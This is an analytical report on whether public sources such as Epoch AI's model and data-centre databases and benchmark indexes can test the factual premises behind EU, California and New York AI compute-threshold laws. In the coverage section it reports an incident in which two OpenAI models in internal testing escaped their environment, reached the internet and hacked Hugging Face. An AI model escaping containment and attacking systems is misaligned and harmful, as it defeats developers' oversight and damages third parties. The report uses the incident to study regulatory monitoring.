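# Public datasets and scientific panels as sources of evidence against the premises of AI regulation

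## What a regulatory premise is and what counts as evidence against it

A regulatory premise is a factual claim about AI that must be true for a rule to work as intended. For example, a law that applies only to models above a certain size depends on larger models being more dangerous, and a law that relies on safety tests depends on the tests finding the dangers that exist. Legislators write some of these claims into the statute and leave others unstated, and any of them can become false while the rule stays in force.

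Several public sources could reveal such a failure. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models with estimates of the computation used to train them, and Stanford University compiles a yearly AI Index. Other groups collect records of AI incidents. Experts also review the research. The International AI Safety Report reviews it for governments, and the United Nations and the European Union each have a scientific panel. The EU panel can formally warn regulators about a particular model by issuing a "qualified alert".

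Lawmakers need such sources because they usually act before they have enough evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action can entrench ineffective policies and delay can leave society exposed to serious risks. Rules made under these conditions contain guesses that somebody has to check afterwards.

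An observation counts as evidence against a premise if it is more probable when the premise is false than when it is true. Bad news about AI does not always meet this test. If the premise is that the largest models are the dangerous ones, a serious crime committed with the help of a small model would count against it. The same crime committed with the help of a very large model would be alarming, but it would fit the premise.

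### Five premises and the provisions that rely on them

The **compute premise** is that training compute above a fixed figure picks out the most capable or dangerous models. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act relies on this premise in its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks. Providers of the most capable ones have extra duties because of the large-scale risk from such models, which the Act calls systemic risk. Under the text in force, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital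 Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change the 10^25 figure. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, comes close to stating the premise when it says that thresholds "should be strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk (quoted from the copy on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold ten times higher. The full text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. New York's Responsible AI Safety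 and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two figures. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The text published by the New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives an effective date of 1 January 2027, so the act is not yet in force as of early December 2026.

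The premise matters more in the two American laws than in the European one. The EU figure creates a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. In California and New York the figure defines a frontier model, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not one, whatever it can do. California's legislature acknowledged this weakness in the findings at the head of SB 53, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

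Thresholds also have to limit the work of supervision. The **count premise** is that only a manageable number of models cross the threshold. No article of the AI Act states this premise, but Article 52 depends on it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, and providers can argue that their own model does not belong on it. Regulators can handle a few dozen models case by case, but hardly several thousand. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described the developers of such models as "a handful of companies" and added that this could change. New York will have a similar burden because the office that administers the RAISE Act must review every critical safety incident report from frontier developers.

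The count premise and the compute premise can conflict. If too many models cross a threshold, a legislature can raise it to make the number manageable again, but doing so does not make the newly exempt models any less dangerous.

The **pace premise** is that capabilities change slowly enough for scheduled reviews of the rule to keep up. Under Article 112 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission reviews the Act's lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices once a year. A broader evaluation is due by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. In California, SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend whether the law's definitions need updating by 1 January each year, starting in 2027. For the first report, the department accepted public comments only until 1 June 2026, seven months before the deadline. A yearly review can therefore rest partly on evidence that is more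 than half a year old when the legislature receives it.

The **testing premise** is that tests before release reveal the dangerous capabilities a model has. Article 55 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments no later than the day it releases the model. Both provisions are much less useful if testers miss dangerous capabilities. The clearest evidence against the premise would be a dangerous capability that the published assessment had ruled out but that users or outside researchers discover after release. A reassuring test result is much harder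 to interpret, because the score is the same whether the model lacks a dangerous capability or the test failed to draw it out.

The **control premise** is that developers can contain and monitor the systems they run. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Both also require reports of critical safety incidents. In California, a report is due within 15 days of the developer discovering the incident. In New York, it is due within 72 hours of the developer determining that an incident has occurred, or knowing enough to reasonably believe so. If a model completely evades its developer's monitoring, neither reporting period starts, so the worst failure of the premise would produce no reports.

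### Where the idea of watching assumptions comes from

Planners in other fields have long monitored the assumptions behind their plans. The think tank RAND developed a method called assumption-based planning, mainly for the US Army, according to RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*. In the standard account, James Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, planners start with a finished plan and list its assumptions. They then identify the assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning that the plan's success rests heavily on them, and vulnerable, meaning that future events could overturn them. The last three steps produce signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions.

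Dewar illustrates these terms with a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio. The guest's availability is a load-bearing assumption. It is vulnerable if this is a first date, and much less so if the dinner is for a spouse's birthday. A forecast of evening rain is a signpost, an event or threshold that shows an assumption is broken or dangerously weak. Booking the table is a shaping action because it helps an assumption hold. Asking a neighbour in advance whether their car is free, in case one's own breaks down, is a hedging action because it prepares for an assumption to fail.

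The same terms apply to AI law. California's decision to count fine-tuning towards its compute threshold is a shaping action, because it prevents developers from staying under the threshold by moving computation to a later stage of training. The Commission's power to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP is a hedge. Signposts are less common. SB 53's finding about models behind the frontier identifies a vulnerable assumption, but the law does not specify what observation would show that the assumption no longer holds.

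Dewar also warns that organisations forget the assumptions behind a plan that succeeds. The assumptions become part of standard procedure and are unchallengeable because everyone accepts them. The assumption behind a number in a statute seems especially easy to forget, since companies and regulators can apply the number for years without reading the recital that explains why it is there.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, applied the method to industrial safety. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015), she argues that decades of searching for general warning signs of accidents, such as maintenance backlogs, have produced little progress. She proposes deriving the signs from the assumptions that led engineers to judge a particular system safe. She defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that such an assumption is broken or dangerously weak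 and that someone must act to prevent an accident. She distinguishes signposts, which planners fix in advance together with a response, from assumption checking, in which managers keep asking during operation whether the assumptions still hold. A dataset with a regularly updated figure suits signposts, while a panel of experts is better suited to assumption checking, which doesn't require anyone to foresee how an assumption will fail.

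One of her requirements is that each indicator, and the action attached to it, be traceable to a particular assumption. A dataset built for another purpose does not meet this requirement until a regulator has written down which premise a number bears on and what value would call for action.

Leveson's main example is the release of toxic gas from the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal, India, in 1984. The plant had stopped using its refrigeration unit, most likely to save money. Staff raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, which lost them the early warning it could have given. An audit two years before the disaster had recorded most of the practices that led to it, but did not prevent it because the company did not make sure that anyone corrected them.

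The evidence that these methods work is thin. Dewar concedes that nobody can directly count the surprises his method has prevented, and points instead to hidden assumptions it uncovered. Leveson argues largely from past accidents and acknowledges that warning signs may be recognisable only in hindsight. Both also write for organisations that can inspect their own operations, whereas a regulator who relies on public sources has to watch other people's laboratories from outside.

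### Coverage, lag and measurement validity

Three properties decide how useful a source is for this kind of watching.

Coverage is the share of the relevant models, events or risks that a source records. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The episode is clear evidence against the control premise, but it did not trigger any disclosure duty under California's SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it. This is partly because SB 53 counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, changes to the bill narrowed some incident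 categories to cases of actual harm. Anyone who judged the control premise only by California's mandatory reports would have missed the event.

Lag is the time between a change in the world and its appearance in a source. California's Office of Emergency Services must receive an incident report within 15 days of the incident's discovery, but these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The public gets an anonymised and aggregated summary once a year, starting in January 2027. The state would learn of an incident from February 2027 within weeks, and the public would learn of it about eleven months later.

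Measurement validity is the degree to which a number reflects what the premise is about. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA's shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month, and Leveson reports that none of them helped to predict the accident. The figures may all have been accurate, but they did not measure the programme's drift towards higher risk. Training compute raises the same problem, because even a perfect count of operations would not directly measure what a model can do.

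### How far one indicator can move a belief

Suppose a regulator is 80% confident in a premise and monitors an indicator that trips 60% of the time if the premise is false and 10% of the time if it is true. Out of 100 such premises, 80 would be true and 20 false, and the indicator would trip for 8 of the true ones and 12 of the false ones. Only 8 of the 20 premises with a tripped indicator are true, so a trip lowers the regulator's confidence from 80% to 40%. The indicator doesn't trip for the other 80 premises, 72 of which are true, so the absence of a trip raises confidence only to 90%.

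If the indicator trips, the regulator's confidence in the premise falls by 40 points, but if it doesn't trip, confidence rises by only 10. A trip is six times as probable when the premise is false as when it is true. The absence of a trip is only 2.25 times as probable when the premise is true as when it is false, because this indicator misses 40% of failures. With a more sensitive indicator that tripped for 90% of false premises and 40% of true ones, the absence of a trip would raise confidence to 96%, and a trip would lower it only to 64%.

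These figures assume that the source records every event that could trigger the indicator. Suppose instead that it records only a fraction of them, and that it misses genuine warnings and false alarms at the same rate.

| Share of relevant events recorded | Trips if premise is false | Trips if premise is true | Confidence after a trip | Confidence after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 10% | 40% | 90% |
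| Half | 30% | 5% | 40% | 84% |
| A quarter | 15% | 2.5% | 40% | 82% |
| None | 0% | 0% | no trip possible | 80% |

A source with poor coverage trips less often, but each trip is as informative as before. Its silence, however, loses almost all its value as evidence. If the source covers only a quarter of cases, the regulator would need six silent reports in a row, or six years of a yearly publication, to be as confident as one silent report from a complete source would justify. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it treats the gaps as random. A source that never records models in internal use will be silent about them every year, so repeated silence adds no evidence about those models.

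Lag and poor validity both make an indicator as likely to trip when the premise is true as when it is false. Lag has this effect until a failure has had time to reach the source, so the lack of a trip isn't evidence about the past few months. If the indicator measures the wrong thing, neither a trip nor the lack of one should change anyone's mind about the premise.

Leveson would object to the 80%. She distrusts probability estimates for new technology, and cites the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787. The assumed rate was one failure in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. She proposes asking only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, and monitoring it if so. That is a sound way to choose which premises to watch, and all five qualify, but it does not settle how much a given signal should count. The starting figure matters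 less for that than it seems to. With the same two trip rates, a regulator who began at 50% would fall to 14% after a trip and rise to 69% without one. The trip rates are harder to estimate than the starting figure, because estimating them requires knowing what a source leaves out.

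## Estimates of training compute: Epoch AI's database of models

A compute threshold works only if somebody knows how much computation went into training each model. Developers often keep this figure private, so researchers and journalists rely heavily on the estimates in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI, a non-profit founded in 2021, publishes the data for free. The records go back to 1950 and also give each model's size, training data and hardware where staff can find or estimate them. The database is most directly relevant to the count premise, because anyone can use it to count the models above a threshold. Researchers can also use it to test the compute premise, but this is riskier because some of the compute figures are estimated from the models' test scores.

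### How a model enters the database

Epoch AI's rules for including a model are loose. It requires reliable documentation that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning, and the model must include a component that learns and must have been trained. An automated search looks for new models every week, and staff add others from news coverage, company announcements and benchmark leaderboards.

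Staff then mark a model as "notable" if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, historical significance, or the best performance of its time on a recognised test. A model also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 prices, or more than 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date if that is higher. Staff can add other models at their discretion. In late November 2026, 1,128 of the 3,731 models in the database were notable. Epoch AI recommends this subset for analysis.

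These definitions have changed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) used the database in April 2025, when a model needed only 1,000 citations, and the database's main page still gives that figure. The same page defines "frontier" models as the top ten by training compute at the time of release, whereas the current field definitions use the top five. Counts from different years are comparable only if the definition stayed the same.

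When a developer releases a model in several sizes or versions, Epoch AI prioritizes the one that used the most compute for inclusion in the database. This is sensible for studying trends, but a regulator who treats each version as a separate model would count more models.

### Four ways to find a compute figure

The simplest case is a developer that publishes the number, as Inflection AI did when it announced that training Inflection-2 had taken 10^25 FLOP. If the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data instead, staff can count the operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes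 about four more. This gives a simple formula:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the formula includes only the active parameters.

The hardware method multiplies the time the chips ran by their peak speed and by their utilization, which is the share of peak speed they achieved. Training Llama 2-70B took 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, each with a peak speed of about 312 trillion operations per second. With an assumed utilization of 40%, Epoch AI gets 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, within 9% of the other estimate. Utilization is usually the least certain input. It is typically between 30% and 50% for large training runs, but the database has a value for only 63 models,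 or 2%. For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

When a developer publishes none of these details, staff can infer a model's compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. For each benchmark, they use models with known compute to fit an S-shaped curve that relates compute to score. They then find the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and take the median. Epoch AI tested this method by hiding known figures and estimating them, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it.

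### Which figures are missing

In late November 2026, the database had a compute figure for 1,429 of its 3,731 models, or 38%. The gaps matter more because they are concentrated among the models that compute thresholds are meant to catch. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models closed (outsiders cannot download them) and publish little about how they trained them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes "limited data for closed frontier models beyond early 2025" in a footnote.

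The record for training compute seems not to have changed in over a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On the same page, it estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026.

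Companies may really have stopped increasing the size of their training runs for a time. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* argues that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, although the estimate relies on reported spending and is uncertain. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the disappointing reception of the very large GPT-4.5 as a reason for growing scepticism inside AI companies about scale. Someone may also have passed the record without disclosing it. The database cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the two have opposite implications for a regulator who wants to know how fast a fixed threshold is becoming outdated.

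The database omits models that nobody outside the company knows about. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) noted in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that laboratories may keep large models secret, and that the number of such models their search had missed was unknown. This limits the database's value for the control premise, which also covers models in internal use.

### How late the database is

Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent models within days of their release, but says less prominent ones can take months. On the main page, it promises to add major models within two weeks. Kumar and Manning left models from 2024 out of the data for their April 2025 forecast because the records for that year were probably still incomplete.

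The relevant delay for a regulator is longer because it starts when training ends. A company may test a model for months before releasing it, and the model cannot enter the database until the public knows it exists. Even then, the new entry often has no compute figure, so the database can list the latest known models and still lack recent data on training compute.

### How wrong an estimate can be

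Each entry has a confidence label, which Epoch AI has defined since June 2024 as a 90% interval. A "Confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 31. The label describes the least certain of three numbers (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure is sometimes more certain than its label suggests.

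If the database gives a model 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold, the probability that the model really exceeded the threshold depends on how uncertain the estimate is. If the errors are log-normal, the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the estimate. About 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, so one standard deviation for a "Confident" estimate is log10(3) / 1.645, or 0.29 powers of ten. The estimate is log10(2), or 0.30 powers of ten, above the threshold. That is 1.04 standard deviations, which gives an 85% probability that the model exceeded the threshold. For a "Speculative" estimate, the standard deviation is 0.91 powers of ten, so the same distance is only 0.33 standard deviations.

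| Label | 90% interval, either way | Chance that a model estimated at 2 × 10^25 exceeds 10^25 | Estimate needed to be 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 85% | 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10 times | 69% | 10^26 |
| Speculative | about 31 times | 63% | 3.1 × 10^26 |

A model with a "Speculative" estimate at twice the threshold is thus only a little more likely than not to exceed it. These percentages are probably slightly too high, because very large models are rarer than smaller ones, so an estimate near the top of the range is more likely to be too high than too low.

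Such errors partly cancel out in a count of models above the threshold, because some models are wrongly included and others wrongly excluded, but they do not cancel out for an individual provider. A regulator could reasonably use a "Speculative" figure as a reason to ask a company for its records, but not as proof that the company has crossed the threshold.

### Why inferred figures cannot test the compute premise

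The benchmark method assumes that models with higher scores used more compute. If a researcher plots the inferred compute figures against scores, the points will fall near a rising curve because the method used that curve to produce the figures. Epoch AI tells users to exclude these figures from any analysis of the relationship between benchmarks and compute, and the database has a field that lets them do so.

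The benchmark method makes the correlation look too strong and, worse, conceals the cases that would count against the premise. For example, a company might discover a more efficient way to train and use 5 × 10^24 FLOP to build a model as capable as others that needed 2 × 10^25. A critic of the compute premise would look for a model this capable below the EU threshold. But if the company did not disclose its compute, the benchmark method would assign the model about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the database would list the counterexample as an ordinary large model with high scores.

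The benchmark method also overestimated training compute in the accuracy test. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V2 with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method put it at 4.6 × 10^24. The error is visible only because the true figure was available. Epoch's staff know about this bias, so they limited the comparison group to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. They did not apply the method to Google's later Gemini 2.0 Pro, because progress in training methods would have made the result too high, or to "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra computation when they answer.

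In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI infers the compute of Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro from benchmark scores. If a test of the compute premise excludes such models, it relies on developers that publish their training details, and these developers may train more or less efficiently than the rest.

Scores also influence which models staff look for. Staff reviewed every recent release from seven companies known to have enough hardware, but they searched for models from lesser-known developers partly by checking leaderboards for scores at least as high as those of known large models. This search could miss a huge but mediocre model from an obscure company. Such a model would be evidence against the compute premise, because it would be less capable than expected from its compute.

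### What the EU counts and what Epoch counts

Even an accurate figure in the database may differ from the amount of compute that counts under the law. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on how to measure training compute. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, providers must count all computation that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, including pre-training (the main phase of training), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, similarly recommended counting all such computation by default and allowing specific exclusions. Jaime Sevilla, a founder of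 Epoch AI, is one of the study's four authors.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute include pre-training, along with the pre-training of any existing model used as a component. Its documentation is inconsistent about fine-tuning. The field definitions include fine-tuning in the total, but the estimation page assigns it to a separate column, which is filled in for only 7% of models. Neither page lists synthetic data.

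This omission can change which side of a threshold a model is on. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, partly on 5 trillion tokens generated by another model with 300 billion active parameters. Generating text requires only the forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter per token, so generating those tokens took 2 × (300 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The total under the EU method is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, while pre-training alone is below it.

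Distillation, a common method in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, raises the same issue. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the EU counts the larger model's compute as well as the smaller model's. Epoch's staff judged that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below 10^25 FLOP because they are small. If OpenAI distilled them from larger models, the EU method could put them above 10^25 FLOP.

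Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Epoch, by contrast, does not treat versions built on the same large model as separate models in its threshold counts.

According to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, providers' own estimates must be accurate to within 30%, whereas the most precise label in the database allows for an error of up to a factor of 3. The database can give a rough idea of how many models the law covers, but only the providers have the information needed to identify them.

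### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI's latest itemised count, from mid-2025, lists 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Another 22 were probably below the threshold, but staff could not confidently rule them out. Epoch rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no compute figure. Staff included GPT-4.1, for example, because it performed better than GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then.

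Six of the 33 models are very close to the line, with estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. One of them, Inflection-2.5, is on the list because of a judgement call by Epoch's staff. Its developer said that training took 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. The staff raised the figure to 10^25 because the model outperformed Inflection-2, which had used that much.

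This evidence mildly supports the count premise for the past, since regulators could handle between 33 and 55 models case by case. The 33 models came from 12 developers, more than the "handful of companies" that the Commission described in 2024, but some of those developers may not offer their models in the EU. However, the count is now well over a year old and predates August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for these models began.

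There is even less information about the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The mid-2025 list contains two models with estimates above it, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Claude Opus 4 may be below the threshold, because Epoch's range for it runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Including Grok 4, the total above the threshold is at least two and probably three.

The database has more recent counts for a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* said that a model trained with more compute than this that can generate language, images or video would indicatively count as a general-purpose AI model. In July 2025, the database had at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 possibly above it, or 327 in total. By late November 2026, the total was 521. The duties for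 these models are lighter than for those with systemic risk, but the increase shows how quickly the number of models above a fixed threshold grows once the frontier has passed it.

### Projections for the next few years

Two forecasts from spring 2025 predict that the number of models above the higher thresholds will grow in the same way. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest one much as they have been since 2010, and counts how many exceed each threshold. Kumar and Manning instead project the total compute available for AI, assign 30–40% of it to training released models, and divide that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

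| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | about 30 | 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 FLOP | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |

Epoch's ranges run from a conservative to an aggressive scenario, while Kumar and Manning's are 90% intervals. The forecasts broadly agree, but they are not independent, since both use Epoch's database of notable models.

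If either forecast is roughly right, the count premise will become hard to defend for the EU threshold before the end of the decade, and for the American one not long afterwards. The projections may be too low for thresholds far below the frontier, because they include only notable models. In May 2025, the database had at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. As training with 10^25 FLOP becomes ordinary, more of the models above that threshold will not be notable either.

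Other factors lower the legal count. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU does not regulate models offered only elsewhere, such as in China, that image and video generators may not qualify as general-purpose, and that the rules may discourage companies from releasing large models in the EU.

Epoch's median projection was for about ten models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, far more than the two or three named above. The forecast may have been too high, which would make the count premise safer than it seemed, or companies may have trained ten such models and disclosed the compute of only a few. The low number is weak evidence for either explanation because there is so little data on closed models since early 2025.

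A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models from growing. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would capture a median of 14–16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. Erben and colleagues argue that compute thresholds work best for identifying the 10–20 most advanced models. A relative threshold would depend even more on good data, because if one developer did not disclose a record run, the threshold would be too low for every other developer.

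### Earlier signs from chips and data centres

Construction of a new data centre is visible long before the site produces a model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. Epoch's data-centre tracker follows construction through satellite images, building and air-quality permits, and company statements.

AI chips produce so much heat that most large sites have cooling equipment outside the buildings. Epoch AI's staff count the cooling units and their fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat the units can remove. From this they calculate the electrical power of the computers inside and then the number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure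 implied by a permit. Epoch AI expects its estimates of the computers' electrical power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

The method can produce large errors if staff misidentify the equipment. They initially mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and estimated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. The cooling model does not cover standard Amazon data centres, because they have no obvious external fans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes it harder for a government to repeat the work.

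The tracker's coverage has grown quickly. It launched with 13 large American sites, and by November 2025 it covered about 15% of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide, as quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* listed 96 sites by late November 2026, and on 3 December it covered an estimated 46% of the world's deployed AI computing power (90% interval 30% to 79%).

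Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also estimates how many chips are sold, using company accounts, analysts' figures and media reports. Most of its 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which makes the estimates far more precise than a "Speculative" figure for a single model. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months as of October 2026.

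For the pace premise, these trackers provide a view of the next few years, which the model database cannot. Meta's Hyperion data centre should have the computing power of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice that of today's largest known site. A legislature could learn from this that much larger training runs will soon be possible, but not whether they will happen, since companies also use their chips for experiments and to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of its compute that year to answer users. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

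The trackers have a more basic limitation for the count premise, because a company does not need a large data centre to cross the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. With the 8-bit arithmetic now common in training and 40% utilization, about 1,500 H100s drawing only about 2 MW would reach it in 100 days. Under the same assumptions, the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, could reach it in under two and a half hours and 10^26 in about a day. Epoch AI acknowledges that its tracker may miss many data centres below 100 MW, so the tracker can give early warning of a new record run but not of another company crossing 10^25 FLOP.

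## Combined test scores: the Epoch Capabilities Index and similar measures

Benchmarks measure what a model can do more directly than training compute does, and a long series of scores could show whether the pace premise still holds. But most benchmarks stop being useful before such a series gets long enough. Epoch AI tries to solve this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from about 40 benchmarks into a single scale.

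### Why a single benchmark does not last

Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

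Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so fourteen months is not unusually short. The AI Act's broad evaluations are four years apart. If the European Commission chose one benchmark as a signpost at one evaluation, that benchmark would probably be useless by the next.

A score also depends on the software that connects the model to the test. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the 100% score. A rule that required action at a score of 90% would apply to this model only with the adapted setup.

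### How the index combines benchmarks

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use item response theory to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Together these predict a score:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = slope × (model capability − benchmark difficulty)

If capability equals difficulty, x is 0 and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar capability more sharply, but over a narrower range.

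To see what happens when a benchmark saturates, suppose three models take an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a hard one with a difficulty of 160, both with a slope of 0.2.

| Model | Capability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 98.2% | 11.9% |
| B | 160 | 99.8% | 50.0% |
| C | 170 | 99.97% | 88.1% |

Suppose that 1% of the answer key is wrong, so each model scores one percentage point less than it should. On the easy benchmark, B's score falls to 98.8% and C's to 99.0%. An analyst working backwards through the formula would put B at about 152 and C at about 153, although C is ten points better. The same error on the hard benchmark would change the estimate for B by only 0.2 points.

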